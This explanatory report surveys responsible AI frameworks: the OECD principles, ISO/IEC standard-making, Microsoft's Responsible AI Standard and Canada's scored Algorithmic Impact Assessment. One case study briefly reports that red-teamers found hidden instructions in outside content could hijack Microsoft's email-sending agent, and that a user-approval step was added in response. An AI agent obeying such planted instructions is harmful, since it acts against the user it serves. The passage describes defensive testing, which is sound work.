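# Responsible AI frameworks: what they contain and how they have been used to set AI standards and testing procedures

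## What a responsible AI framework is and what it contains

A responsible AI framework is a document that states aims for AI systems, such as safety or fairness, and the steps, roles and records meant to achieve them. Companies write these frameworks for their own engineers, governments write them for their agencies or for industry, and international bodies write them for anyone willing to use them. Most are voluntary. They are meant to turn questions too vague to answer directly, such as whether a system is fair, into tasks that a particular person can carry out and an outsider can check afterwards.

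The term "responsible AI" is used loosely, so a framework's title doesn't reliably indicate what it contains. Göllner, Tropmann-Frick and Brumen (2024), in *Responsible Artificial Intelligence*, reviewed 254 research papers from 2020 and 2021 and found only five that explicitly set out what makes AI "responsible". Researchers often used the term interchangeably with "ethical AI" and "trustworthy AI". Gadekallu, Dev and colleagues (2025), in *Framework, Standards, Applications and Best practices of Responsible AI*, found no agreed definition of "trustworthy AI" either.

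### From principles to frameworks

Responsible AI frameworks grew out of the principles documents of the late 2010s. A principle is a broad aim, such as fairness or transparency, that is not yet specific enough to check. Google and SAP published principles in 2018, and governments, professional associations and campaign groups published their own. By April 2019 there were at least 84 such documents, 88% of them issued after 2016. They shared much of the same vocabulary. Transparency appeared in 73 of the 84, justice and fairness in 68, avoidance of harm and responsibility in 60 each, and privacy in 47.

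The documents agreed less on what the headings meant. Some issuers took fairness to mean removing bias, others a right to appeal against decisions, and others fair access to AI's benefits. Few of the documents that called for responsibility defined it, and the parties they held responsible ranged from individual developers to "industry". The documents gave engineers little guidance on what to do differently.

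One set of principles gained standing between governments. The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) came from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a body of 38 mostly wealthy countries, and the G20 drew its own AI principles from it within weeks. It has five principles:

- inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being
- the rule of law, human rights and democratic values, a heading that also takes in fairness and privacy
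- transparency and explainability
- robustness, security and safety
- accountability

The OECD's council revised the text in 2023, to update its definition of an AI system, and again in May 2024. The text now defines an AI system, roughly, as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to produce predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. The 2024 revision added that people should be able to override, repair or retire a system that risks causing undue harm. It also expanded the passages on risk management and traceability (keeping track of data, processes and decisions) and moved them under accountability. These changes bring the text closer to procedure, but it still consists of aims, and an OECD recommendation is a political commitment that is not legally binding. In 2026 the OECD published its Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI, which gives companies practical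 advice on applying the principles.

### Frameworks, standards, laws and certificates

Unlike a statement of principles, a responsible AI framework sets out steps to take. *A Matrix for Selecting Responsible AI Frameworks* (Narayanan and Schoeberl, 2023), a survey of the field for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), uses this distinction. It includes only guidance that enables "systematic and actionable tasks" and excludes regulations, formal standards and bare lists of principles.

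Electropedia, the online vocabulary of the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), defines a formal standard in its entry *standard* (2013) as a "document, established by consensus and approved by a recognized body", which sets rules, guidelines or characteristics for common and repeated use. A company can issue a framework on its own authority but not a formal standard, so Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard is a framework despite its name. A law differs from both because it binds people whether or not they have agreed to it.

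Certificates and accreditations are findings about someone's compliance. Conformity assessment is the procedure for showing that a product, system or organisation meets set requirements. *Conformity assessment*, from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), explains that these requirements may come from a standard, a regulation or a contract. Certification is an outside body's written statement that the requirements are met. Accreditation is a formal finding that a certifier or testing firm is competent to do its work. ISO writes standards but does not certify anyone, so no company can be "certified by ISO". Certifiers do not have to be accredited. ISO recommends checking for accreditation but adds that a certifier without it is not necessarily disreputable.

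The standard ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles, records and reviews an organisation uses to control its AI work. A certificate against the standard covers this management system and is not a test result for any particular AI product.

In practice, the categories of framework and standard overlap. *A Five-Layer Framework for AI Governance* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) lists the AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) among standards, while Narayanan and Schoeberl, who excluded standards, count it as a framework. The OECD calls its own recommendation the first intergovernmental "standard" on AI. It is safer to classify a document by who approved it, how they approved it, and what happens to someone who ignores it.

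### Four layers, and one principle followed down them

Although the terms vary, the content of a responsible AI framework usually falls into four layers: a principle, a desired outcome, a process and evidence. For example, the principle might be fairness in a tool that reads job applications and recommends a shortlist.

The employer's principles include commitments to fairness and non-discrimination, similar to those in the OECD text. These commitments are too general for anyone to fail an inspection against them.

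The desired outcome defines fairness for this tool, and the employer may have to choose between equal error rates and equal selection rates across groups. Suppose the tool shortlists 80% of qualified applicants and 10% of unqualified ones in every group, so its error rates are equal. If half the applicants in one group are qualified and only 30% in another, the tool will shortlist 45% of the first group and 31% of the second. The ratio between those rates, known as the impact ratio, is about 0.69, and by that measure the tool looks unfair. When the share of qualified applicants differs between groups, no tool that distinguishes qualified applicants from unqualified ones can equalise both its error rates and its selection rates. If a framework lists only "fairness" as the goal, whoever writes the code has to make this choice.

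The process part of a framework assigns the work. Google's published practices, as Narayanan and Schoeberl summarise them, include setting concrete fairness goals, using representative data, examining performance on subgroups and stress-testing the system on difficult cases. For the shortlisting tool, a framework would also specify who carries out each of these steps, who signs off the result, and when the team must repeat them, for instance after every update.

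Outsiders can examine two kinds of evidence, which come from process checks and technical tests. A process check uses documents, such as a signed approval or minutes of the meeting where the fairness measure was chosen, to determine whether the organisation carried out a step. A technical test measures how the system behaves, using data such as shortlisting rates by group. Some frameworks, including Singapore's AI Verify, call for both. The difference matters because an employer could produce every required document and still have a hiring tool that turns away qualified women.

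### The common tools

Most frameworks draw on the same few procedures. Organisations use two of these, impact assessments and review boards, to decide whether a project should go ahead. An impact assessment is a structured review of who an AI system could affect, how badly, and what the organisation will do about it. It is most useful early, when the project is still easy to change or drop. A review board has the authority to approve a project, attach conditions or stop it, and the power to stop projects distinguishes it from an advisory committee.

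Other procedures document models and datasets. A model card is a short document that describes where a trained model came from, what data it relies on, and which uses its makers intend or rule out. The format also encourages developers to report test results for intersecting groups, such as older women, because a good average can hide poor results for one group. Dataset documentation provides similar information about data. A data statement, one version for language data, records why the compilers chose the texts, who the speakers were, and who labelled the material.

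A benchmark is a fixed set of test inputs with a scoring rule, used to compare systems. An evaluator, which may be a person, a rule or another model, scores the outputs. A threshold set in advance determines whether the system passes or what must happen next. Red teaming is deliberately trying to make a system fail in order to find its weaknesses. It can reveal failures that benchmarks miss, but finding none may only mean that the testers ran out of time or ideas. Benchmarks and red teaming both feature in frontier safety frameworks, the plans that AI developers publish for testing their most capable models for severe risks and acting on the results.

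The remaining tools apply once people are using the system. Monitoring means tracking errors, complaints and changes in the inputs. For example, a shortlisting tool that passed its tests in spring may be used on quite different applicants by autumn. Incident reporting gives staff, users or outsiders a way to record harm, or a near miss, and pass it to someone who can act on it. In 2025 Agarwal and Nene judged incident reporting underdeveloped because most jurisdictions lacked a legal duty to report, a shared set of categories and a systematic procedure.

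### Who a framework is for

No framework uses all of these tools equally, and many are addressed to no group more specific than "AI practitioners". Narayanan and Schoeberl built their matrix to address this problem, sorting 45 entries by intended user and focus.

The users of a responsible AI framework are either development and production teams (engineers, data scientists, product managers, subject experts) or governance teams (executives, owners, board members). A framework can focus on an AI system's components, such as its data or model; its lifecycle, from design to retirement; or its characteristics, such as explainability or privacy. Many frameworks combine two or three of these. Model cards focus on components and are for developers. NIST's framework focuses on the lifecycle and is for governance teams, and Microsoft's focuses on characteristics and is for developers.

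A data scientist who needs to document a training set would look in the matrix among the developer entries on components and lifecycle, and might pick Datasheets for Datasets, a template for that purpose. An executive who wants ethical habits across a marketing firm would look among the governance entries on characteristics, which include Salesforce's AI Ethics Maturity Model, and neither document would be much help with the other task.

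Of the 45 entries in the matrix, 31 are intended for governance teams and 26 deal at least partly with characteristics. Narayanan and Schoeberl warn that frameworks about characteristics can invite ethics washing, in which an organisation advertises values it doesn't intend to put into practice. Their sample is also skewed, because they searched outwards from three well-known documentation frameworks and through newsletters from January 2021 to June 2022. That period was before ChatGPT, so the matrix offers little information about frameworks written for today's general-purpose models. It also sorts frameworks by use and does not measure whether they work.

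### How a formal standard is made

A framework can be published as soon as its owner approves it, but an international standard must first pass a series of votes by national standards bodies, one per country. The ISO/IEC Directives (ISO/IEC, 2026), a joint rulebook whose current edition took effect on 5 October 2026, set out the procedure. The national bodies that have signed up to work actively on a committee are its participating members.

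| Stage | What happens | What it takes to move on |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | A national body, or another body with the right to propose, submits a project; the ballot normally lasts 12 weeks | Two-thirds of participating members voting, and at least four or five of them (depending on committee size) naming experts to do the work |
| Drafting | A working group of experts writes a working draft | Consensus in the group |
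| Committee draft | Members comment, normally for eight weeks | Consensus among participating members, as judged by the chair |
| Enquiry ballot | All national bodies vote over 12 weeks | Two-thirds of participating members' votes in favour, and no more than a quarter of all votes against |
| Final ballot | All national bodies vote over six weeks on a text closed to technical changes | The same two conditions |
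| Publication | The central office corrects errors and publishes | |

A committee may skip the committee draft, and a text that passes the enquiry ballot without needing technical changes goes straight to publication. Consensus means that no important interest maintains its opposition on a matter of substance, even if agreement is not unanimous. The committee's leadership decides whether consensus has been reached. Objectors have a right to be heard and to appeal, but they cannot veto the text.

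Projects have 36 months to reach the final ballot, which is a long time in AI. They can get one extension of up to 12 months, and the central office cancels any that miss the deadline. CSIRO's *RAI Standards*, a guide from Australia's national science agency, lists among the drawbacks of standards that they are hard to change once widely adopted. Standards bodies have generally reviewed their documents at least every five years, and the AI Standards Hub's *Standards at a glance* predicts that AI standards will need replacing more often. From May 2027, according to ISO (2026), committees will manage reviews through a "stability date" for each document.

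### Four routes from framework to standard

The simplest way to use a framework in a standard is to reuse its text. ISO/IEC rules allow a standard's content to come from existing national standards, journal articles, original research or descriptions of commercial products, so a committee can start from a framework that people already use, provided the copyright holder agrees.

People who write a framework can also join the committee. National bodies nominate experts to the working groups, and according to ISO, those experts act independently rather than as national delegates. Not-for-profit organisations can take part directly through a liaison. The fullest kind of liaison lets them propose projects, comment on drafts and appoint experts, but not vote. Companies do not qualify for a liaison, so their engineers need to be nominated by a national body or a liaison organisation.

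A crosswalk is a table that matches the items of one framework to those of another, or to a standard, without changing either document. It helps an organisation see which of its existing records it can use for both. AusNCP's *OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* (2026), an Australian government notice, describes OECD plans for an online tool that would let companies compare national frameworks with the new guidance. A match shows that two documents cover the same subject, but not that meeting one satisfies the other.

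Finally, a law or contract can name a framework, giving it the force of a standard without a committee vote. Legislators more often name formal standards. In the European Union, a harmonised standard is a European standard written at the European Commission's request to support a law. Once the EU's Official Journal cites it, anyone who follows it is presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers, a rule called presumption of conformity. A large buyer can name a framework in a tender without any such process, and suppliers who want the work will have to follow it.

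## A company's own rules: Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard

Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard is a set of product rules the company wrote for its own engineering teams. Microsoft began using the first version internally in autumn 2019. Microsoft (2022) published the second in June 2022, in a 27-page edition that leaves out the internal links and examples, so outsiders can read most of what the company told its staff to do. More than 30 people wrote it, including research scientists, lawyers, designers and engineers, according to a Microsoft reference guide.

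### What version 2 contains

The document has 17 numbered goals grouped under six principles. Each goal describes an outcome, and most have numbered requirements, which are steps a team must carry out and usually record.

| Principle | Goals |
|---|---|
| Accountability | A1 impact assessment; A2 oversight of significant adverse impacts; A3 fitness for purpose; A4 data governance; A5 human oversight and control |
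| Transparency | T1 intelligibility for decision-making; T2 communication to stakeholders; T3 disclosure of AI interaction |
| Fairness | F1 quality of service; F2 allocation of resources and opportunities; F3 less stereotyping, demeaning and erasing output |
| Reliability and safety | RS1 reliability and safety guidance; RS2 failures and remediations; RS3 monitoring, feedback and evaluation |
| Privacy and security | PS1 privacy; PS2 security |
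| Inclusiveness | I1 accessibility |

Nine of the goals apply to every AI system and five only to certain kinds, such as systems that inform decisions about people. The privacy, security and accessibility goals are one sentence each and refer teams to other company policies.

Goal F2 shows how specific the requirements can be. It covers systems that directly affect who gets opportunities in areas such as employment, housing and healthcare, so it would apply to the shortlisting tool described earlier. The team must identify the groups at risk, check its datasets and choose its metrics. For each metric, it must document "the target maximum difference (absolute or relative) between the rates" at which groups receive the opportunity. That tool picked 45% of one group and 31% of another, a difference of 14 percentage points. If the team had set its maximum at 10 points, the difference would have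 exceeded it.

F2 specifies which gap to measure, but the team sets the target. If the tool misses the target, the team must reconsider its data and design, document any "justifiable factors" behind the remaining gap, and tell customers about it. F2 doesn't forbid releasing a tool that misses its target. Under Goal F1, which may also apply to the tool, the team sets a target for the gap in performance, such as error rates. As the earlier arithmetic showed, a team can't always close both gaps at once, and the Standard has no rule for choosing between them. It acknowledges that narrowing a gap may appear to reduce performance, and tells teams to work out the trade-off with their attorney.

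### From impact assessment to release

A project starts with an impact assessment form. The template, which Microsoft (2022) released alongside the Standard, has five sections: system information, intended uses, adverse impact, data requirements and a summary. For each intended use, the team lists the people affected and the possible benefits and harms to each, and names the demographic groups that need attention. The team also rates the maturity of the technology, the complexity of the task, the role of humans and the unpredictability of the setting.

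The team then describes how the system could fail or be misused and who would be harmed. Finally, it matches the harms to goals in the Standard and, if a goal doesn't apply, explains why. The assessment isn't scored, so the outcome depends on the reviewers' judgement. The reviewers must approve it before development starts. The team has to update it at least once a year, whenever it adds an intended use, and before each new release stage.

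Some projects need more than this. If law or company policy restricts a use, the team must follow the rules for that Restricted Use. A Sensitive Use is one where use or misuse of the system could:

- affect someone's legal position or access to things like credit, jobs or healthcare
- cause significant physical or psychological injury
- restrict someone's human rights

The team must report a Sensitive Use to Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI, which runs a separate review that can add requirements. Custom Neural Voice, which produces a synthetic copy of a person's voice, went through this review. In the post announcing version 2, Microsoft said the review led it to restrict which customers could use the service, define acceptable uses, and add technical checks to confirm that the speaker was actively taking part.

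Before release, the team tests the system against its "Responsible Release Criteria", the thresholds it set earlier. Missing a threshold doesn't automatically stop the release. Under the human oversight goal, the team consults its reviewers and writes a plan for managing the gap until the team can close it. Under the reliability goal, it must reassess the intended uses and update the documentation, which could mean supporting fewer uses. If evidence emerges later that a system isn't fit for some use, the team must either stop promoting that use and alert customers, fix the problem, or discontinue the system.

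Two groups within Microsoft can refuse to let a system proceed, and nobody outside the company takes part in the decision. Reviewers can withhold approval before development, and the Office of Responsible AI decides how to proceed when certain Sensitive Uses don't meet their release criteria. The published text lets each part of the company choose its reviewers. At a minimum, the template requires the team's own product or program manager to confirm that the form is complete.

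### Speech recognition: a failure that shaped the rules

In *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (2020), Koenecke, Nam and colleagues tested speech-to-text systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on recorded interviews with 73 Black and 42 white speakers in the United States. They took 2,141 short clips from each group, 19.8 hours in all, and matched them by the speaker's age and gender and the length of the clip. They compared each machine transcript with a human one and calculated the word error rate, which is the number of words the machine got wrong, left out or added, divided by the number of words in the human transcript.

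The five systems averaged 35 errors per 100 words for Black speakers and 19 for white speakers. Microsoft's system was the most accurate but had a similar gap, with about 27 errors for Black speakers and 15 for white speakers. The gap was just as large when the two groups spoke identical phrases, so the researchers traced it to the systems' handling of sound rather than to vocabulary or grammar. However, all the white speakers lived in California and all the Black speakers in the eastern United States, so regional accents may account for some of the difference.

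In response to the criticism, Microsoft conceded that its testing before release had not accounted well enough for the diversity of people's speech. It brought in a sociolinguist and set out to collect more varied data. Microsoft says version 2 of the Standard "records the pattern" it followed in this work. The work therefore shaped the Standard and is not an example of the Standard being used to find a problem. It also doesn't show that version 1 failed, because the researchers submitted their paper in October 2019, around the time that version came into use.

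More varied training data plausibly narrowed the gap, but Microsoft's post gives no error rates from after the repair. The problem persisted in other companies' products. *Decoding disparities* (Zolnoori, Vergez and colleagues, 2024) tested four systems, two from Amazon and two open-source, on conversations between nurses and patients at home. All four did significantly worse for Black patients, according to a summary in *Beyond Time Saved*, a 2026 paper on AI note-taking for nurses.

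### Facial analysis: features withdrawn

Microsoft's Azure Face service lets customers build face analysis into their own software. On 21 June 2022, the day it published the Standard, Microsoft announced it would retire the features that inferred a person's emotional state, gender, age, smile, hair, facial hair and makeup. The features closed to new customers that day, while existing customers kept access for longer, according to The Independent's *Microsoft retires controversial AI that can guess your emotions* (2022).

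On emotions, Microsoft cited the lack of scientific agreement about what they are, doubts that inferences from faces are reliable across regions and demographic groups, and privacy. It linked the decision to goal A3, fitness for purpose, which requires a team to document how well a model's output represents what it is meant to represent. More training data would not have solved this problem, because measuring how accurately a system detects anger requires agreement on what counts as anger.

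The withdrawal was partial. A company manager said in Silicon Republic's *Microsoft restricts facial recognition tech in push for ‘responsible AI’* that Microsoft still saw value in these capabilities for "controlled accessibility scenarios". Face detection, which locates a face and notes details such as glasses or head position, stayed open to everyone. Microsoft began requiring new customers to apply for access to facial recognition. In the same announcement, it gave existing customers until 30 June 2023 to get their use approved or lose the service.

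Microsoft removed working features and named the Standard as a reason, which is better evidence than the speech case that the Standard changed a product. But Microsoft might have removed them anyway, because public concern about surveillance and bias in facial recognition had been growing for years.

### What has changed since 2022

Microsoft added requirements for generative AI in 2023, and guidance on agents and on systems that remember their users in 2024 and 2025. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) describes how the company has since rebuilt the Standard while keeping its six principles. A Developer Chapter now covers the models, platforms and applications that Microsoft builds, and a new Deployer Chapter covers other companies' AI applications that Microsoft puts into use. Some requirements always apply, while others apply only in particular scenarios, such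 as agents or emotionally sensitive conversations. Microsoft can revise the scenario-specific requirements as capabilities and risks change, according to its *Responsible AI in 2026* (2026). Version 2 relied on teams listing a system's intended uses in advance, which is easier for a transcription service than for an agent that chooses its own steps.

The Deployer Chapter also prohibits some deployments more clearly than version 2 did: those in restricted categories "cannot proceed". But the transparency report only summarises the new requirements, so readers can't tell from it whether, for instance, teams must still set a maximum gap between groups.

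From July 2025 to June 2026, Microsoft carried out more than 450 Sensitive Use reviews and nearly 2,500 reviews of generative AI products and features. It has handled over 1,900 Sensitive Use submissions since 2019, so almost a quarter of them came in that year. More than 30% of the year's cases involved agents or similar autonomous features. The figures show that teams use the process, but Microsoft doesn't report how many projects the reviewers rejected, delayed or altered, so it's unclear how often a review changes a project.

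The report's case studies give some idea of the changes. Copilot Cowork, an agent that can send emails and manage calendars, qualified for a Sensitive Use review because it acts on a user's behalf. The reviewers and Microsoft's red team identified several risks, including hidden instructions in outside content that could hijack the agent. The product team made the agent get the user's approval before sending or changing content, unless the user had already given permission. Microsoft reports that tests showed "a higher degree of resistance" to the risks, but gives no scores or thresholds. It released the agent to a limited group in March 2026 and generally in June.

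In another case, the team behind the image generator MAI-Image-1 found that a harmless request, such as one for people on a trampoline, could produce pictures of children even though the user had not asked for them. The team adjusted the safety filter, accepting that it would also block some harmless images. Microsoft discloses this tradeoff but again does not say how many harmless images the filter blocks.

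### Links to outside frameworks and standards

Microsoft organises its risk work under the four functions of the US NIST AI Risk Management Framework (govern, map, measure and manage) and adds its own review before release. While rebuilding the Standard, Microsoft also compared it with more than 100 enacted and proposed laws.

Microsoft lists nine products, including Microsoft 365 Copilot, GitHub Copilot and Copilot Health, as certified under ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems. Version 2 of the Responsible AI Standard left the process entirely to employees. Certification adds outside auditors, but they assess only the management system.

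Microsoft also helped develop ISO/IEC 42001. Its staff may well have brought ideas from the Responsible AI Standard into the international one, but Microsoft doesn't say which provisions they worked on or trace any clause back to its own standard. The company also took part in an OECD-led task force that revised a voluntary reporting framework for AI developers, published in May 2026, and worked on safety benchmarks with the engineering consortium MLCommons.

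### The objection that Microsoft judges itself

A company that writes, applies and enforces its own rules can relax them when they become expensive. As an example, critics usually cite Microsoft's ethics and society team, which helped designers apply the company's AI principles to products. The team had about 30 people in 2020. Platformer's *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams* revealed that Microsoft cut it to about seven in October 2022 and eliminated it in March 2023, during layoffs of 10,000 people across the company. In *Microsoft’s A.I. ethics layoffs send a worrying signal*, Meyer (2023) asked whether Microsoft had decided that it could focus too much on AI ethics.

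After the first cut, John Montgomery, a vice president for AI, told the team that much of it would move elsewhere because of pressure from chief technology officer Kevin Scott and chief executive Satya Nadella to get OpenAI's models to customers quickly. In a recording of his remarks that Platformer obtained, he called the pressure "very very high".

The team had also warned that Bing Image Creator, an image generator built on OpenAI's technology, could imitate living artists. The team suggested blocking their names from prompts and creating a marketplace for their work. Employees told Platformer that Microsoft did neither before launching the tool in test countries. Microsoft said it had modified the tool before launch to address the team's concerns.

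On the layoffs, Microsoft replied that over the previous six years it had increased the number of people working on responsible AI, both in product teams and in the Office of Responsible AI, which it kept. Montgomery had said the earlier cut moved the work closer to the people building products. Later events partly support Microsoft, because the Standard survived and the company now runs far more reviews than the 2023 critics might have expected.

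Yet the layoffs could weaken the Standard without changing its text. One former employee recalled that product staff would read the principles and say, "I don't know how this applies". The ethics and society team's job was to show them, and an outsider reading the Standard would not have noticed that this help was gone. Executives with products to ship also still oversee the programme. Kevin Scott co-leads the council that supervises it, which gives responsible AI a powerful sponsor but also gives him a stake in both sides of any argument about speed.

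## A scored questionnaire for government: Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment

Microsoft's reviewers judge an impact assessment as a whole, without a score. Canada's federal government uses a scored questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA), in which the total points determine one of four impact levels, each with its own safeguards. Federal departments must complete the AIA under the Directive on Automated Decision-Making, a binding internal policy of the Treasury Board, the cabinet committee responsible for the government's internal management. The Directive took effect on 1 April 2019, and departments had a year to comply.

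A department completes the AIA when it starts designing a system and again before the system goes into use. It must then publish the final version, so outsiders can check its answers as well as the rules it works under.

### Which systems the Directive covers

The Directive applies to about 97 federal institutions, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. It covers systems that replace or assist human judgement in making an administrative decision, meaning one that could affect someone's legal rights, privileges or interests. The system must affect real people, even if only in a pilot. Systems from before April 2020 are exempt until a department significantly changes them.

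A system is covered even if an official makes the final decision. Showing the official a score, a recommendation or a summary is enough. For example, in February 2026 Veterans Affairs Canada published an *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* (2026) for an AI tool that summarises medical and service records for staff who decide disability claims. The shortlisting tool described earlier would also be covered if a department used it to fill jobs.

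The system doesn't have to use AI. A system that applies rules staff wrote from their own experience counts, but one that only applies a fixed legal criterion, such as a minimum age, does not. Spam filters and chatbots that direct people to web pages are also outside the scope.

The largest gaps in the Directive's coverage come from which institutions it applies to. The Canada Revenue Agency, the federal tax authority, is exempt under its own statute. The armed forces and national security systems are also exempt, although the government encourages departments to follow as much of the Directive as they can when they use national security systems for administrative decisions.

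### How the score works

The current questionnaire has 65 risk questions and 41 mitigation questions, according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, a page dated 28 May 2026. The Secretariat is the Treasury Board's administrative arm. Each area has a maximum score:

| Area | Questions | Maximum points |
|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 |
| System | 9 | 17 |
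| Algorithm | 9 | 15 |
| Decision | 1 | 8 |
| Impact | 20 | 52 |
| Data | 16 | 55 |
| **Raw impact score** | **65** | **169** |
| Consultations | 4 | 10 |
| De-risking and mitigation measures | 37 | 67 |
| **Mitigation score** | **41** | **77** |

The tool turns the two totals into a current score:

- If the mitigation score is below 80% of its maximum, the current score equals the raw impact score.
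- If the mitigation score is 80% or more of its maximum, the current score is the raw impact score minus 15%.

The current score, as a percentage of 169, determines the level. Level I (little to no impact) runs from 0% to 25%, Level II (moderate) from 26% to 50%, Level III (high) from 51% to 75%, and Level IV (very high) from 76% to 100%.

The reduction is all or nothing. Since 80% of 77 is 61.6, a department with 61 mitigation points gets no reduction and one with 62 gets the full reduction. This can change the impact level of a system near a boundary. A raw score of 140 is 83%, which is Level IV, but the reduction lowers it to 70%, which is Level III.

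Questions about data also carry slightly more points than questions about impact, so a system can gain many points for drawing on several databases even if its decisions do little harm. The instructions tell departments to choose the lowest-scoring option when they don't know an answer. This is cautious for mitigation questions, where it denies credit for unconfirmed safeguards, but for risk questions it can lower a system's risk score because the department knows little about the system.

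### A study permit system, worked through

On 12 November 2025, Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC) released an assessment of its Study Permit Extension Eligibility Model on Canada's *Open Government Portal*. The model sorts applications from foreign students in Canada who want to extend their permits. It can find a routine applicant eligible but can't refuse anyone or recommend a refusal. Officers handle the files it can't approve, screen every applicant for security and criminality, and make all final decisions.

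IRCC completed version 1.0.1 of the questionnaire and got a raw impact score of 58 and a mitigation score of 69, as reported in Immigration News Canada's *Canada's New Automation Tool To Fast-Track Study Permit Extensions* (2025). With the maximums in the table, the calculation is:

1. 69 ÷ 77 = 90%, so the model qualifies for the reduction.
2. 58 × 0.85 = 49.3, the current score.
3. 49.3 ÷ 169 = 29%, which is Level II.

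Without the reduction, the model would be at 34%, which is also Level II, so its mitigation score didn't affect its level. It would have if the model had nine fewer risk points, because a raw score of 49 gives 29% (Level II) without the reduction and just under 25% (Level I) with it. To reach Level III with the reduction, the model would need a raw score of about 102.

IRCC's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* (2023) shows the points for individual answers about two tools that sort work permit applications and can also approve eligibility. IRCC used version 0.10.0 of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, an older edition with 51 risk questions worth up to 126 points and 34 mitigation questions worth up to 46. The tools scored 52 for risk, or 41%, which made them Level II. They scored 35 for mitigation, two points short of the 37 needed for the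 reduction.

Six of IRCC's "yes" answers added four points each. Four of these concerned whether the stakes were very high, whether the system made assessments requiring judgement, whether it used data from several sources, and whether it connected to other IT systems. Answering "no" to those four questions, for zero points each, would have lowered the raw score to 36, or 29%, which is still Level II. Two more mitigation points would then have lowered the tools to 24% and Level I.

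A single answer can change the level of a system near a boundary. An employment insurance system in the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results*, also scored with the older questionnaire, got 30 of 126 points (24%), which put it at Level I. One more four-point answer would have raised it to 27% and Level II, where it would have needed a peer review.

### What each level triggers

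The government last amended the Directive on 24 June 2025. The table below follows the draft in the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), which officials circulated during the review that led to those amendments. The adopted text differs from the draft, at least in its numbering, so a department should check the details against the Directive.

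| Safeguard | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer review | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts |
| Notice | Plain-language notice that the system is in use | Same | Notice must also point to a published explanation | Same as III |
| Human involvement | System may decide alone; staff check quality and can override it | Same | A human makes the final decision | Same as III |
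| Explanation | General account of how the system works | Also individual reasons for a refusal or regulatory action | Same as II | Same as II |
| Analysis of effects on different groups | None | Required | Required | Required |
| Staff training | General | General | Technical and recurring | Technical and recurring |
| Approval | Assistant deputy minister | Assistant deputy minister | Deputy head of the department | Treasury Board |

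An assistant deputy minister is the senior official responsible for the programme, and a deputy head is usually the department's top civil servant. IRCC's study permit model was Level II, which allows a system to make decisions without an officer, so IRCC went further than required when it kept officers in charge of every final decision.

At every impact level, the department must have processes for testing its data and model for unintended bias before a system goes into use, and it must monitor the results afterwards. Unlike Microsoft's fairness goals, this rule doesn't require the department to set a maximum gap between groups. A department can meet it with a weak test, although peer reviewers may object at Level II and above.

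Putting the required safeguards in place doesn't lower a system's level; only a new AIA with updated information can. Departments must update their assessments on a schedule and whenever a system's functions or scope change.

### Uptake and amendments

IRCC often uses the tool and had released at least six assessments on the portal by November 2025. They include assessments of systems for passports, work permits, and people fleeing the war in Ukraine. But it is hard to judge compliance from the number of published AIAs without knowing how many systems should have one.

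For years the public had no central list to make that comparison. In 2022 the Secretariat received 20 submissions in the first phase of consultations on the Directive. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Phase 1 of Stakeholder Engagement on the 3rd Review of the DADM* reports that the submissions broadly supported the Secretariat's proposals, but also called for a public register, stronger oversight, and AIAs that were better and easier to find. The Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government* describes an early version of an AI register that the government has since published. Officials compiled it from published AIAs, access-to-information requests, and answers to parliamentary questions. If a department failed to publish an AIA for a system, that system might therefore be missing from the register too, unless it appeared in one of the other sources.

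The submissions also asked the Secretariat to examine whether the existing requirements worked, which is harder to determine than whether departments complete the form. The published scores reflect how risky a department thought its system was, but they don't measure whether the safeguards reduced mistakes or unfair decisions.

Amendments have addressed some of the gaps. According to the Government of Canada's *Amendments to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the 2023 changes extended the Directive to services inside government and required departments to publish the AIA before launch. They also added measures on bias testing, explanation and peer review. The 2025 amendments aimed to make senior officials more accountable and improve testing and monitoring, and the questionnaire gained more detailed questions about systems, algorithms and impacts.

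The 2024 draft of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* would require departments to record complaints, unexpected impacts and cases where staff override the system, then use those records to correct problems. It would also require the assistant deputy minister to approve Level I and II systems, which previously needed no specific approval. The draft dropped the duty to release government-owned source code and the section on penalties, which had allowed any penalty available under the Financial Administration Act.

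### Departments score themselves

The department that wants to use a system also answers the questions that determine the system's impact level, which leaves it considerable discretion. In the work permit assessment, IRCC answered that the stakes of the decisions were very high, but chose "little to no impact" for all five questions about effects on rights, equality and privacy, health, economic interests and the environment. Those five answers added five of the 52 points, while the questions about data added 22.

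IRCC's reason was that the tools can approve eligibility but never refuse it. The distinction is fair, but it leaves out indirect effects. An applicant whose case the tools wrongly treat as complex may wait longer than a similar applicant whom they approve, and the delay matters to someone who needs a permit to work.

IRCC also answered "no" when asked whether the algorithm would be a "(trade) secret", which added no points. Elsewhere on the form, it wrote that the rules may not be disclosed to the public, to protect the immigration system. It may have taken the question to mean commercial secrecy. Another department could reasonably have answered "yes" and got a higher score for the same system.

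The government's main check on self-scoring is peer review. Its *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* confirms that this is mandatory from Level II upwards. The department must publish the review or a plain-language summary before launch. But Level I systems need no peer review, so a department that wrongly scores a system at Level I can also avoid the outside check that might have caught the mistake.

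The reviewer can also come from inside government. In IRCC's *Peer Review of the International Experience Canada Work Permit Eligibility Model*, data scientists from the foreign ministry, Global Affairs Canada, reviewed a model for sorting young people's work permit applications. They relied on documents that IRCC supplied, including the AIA. Technical experts can spot weak reasoning in such documents, but they depend on the department's account of how the model behaves.

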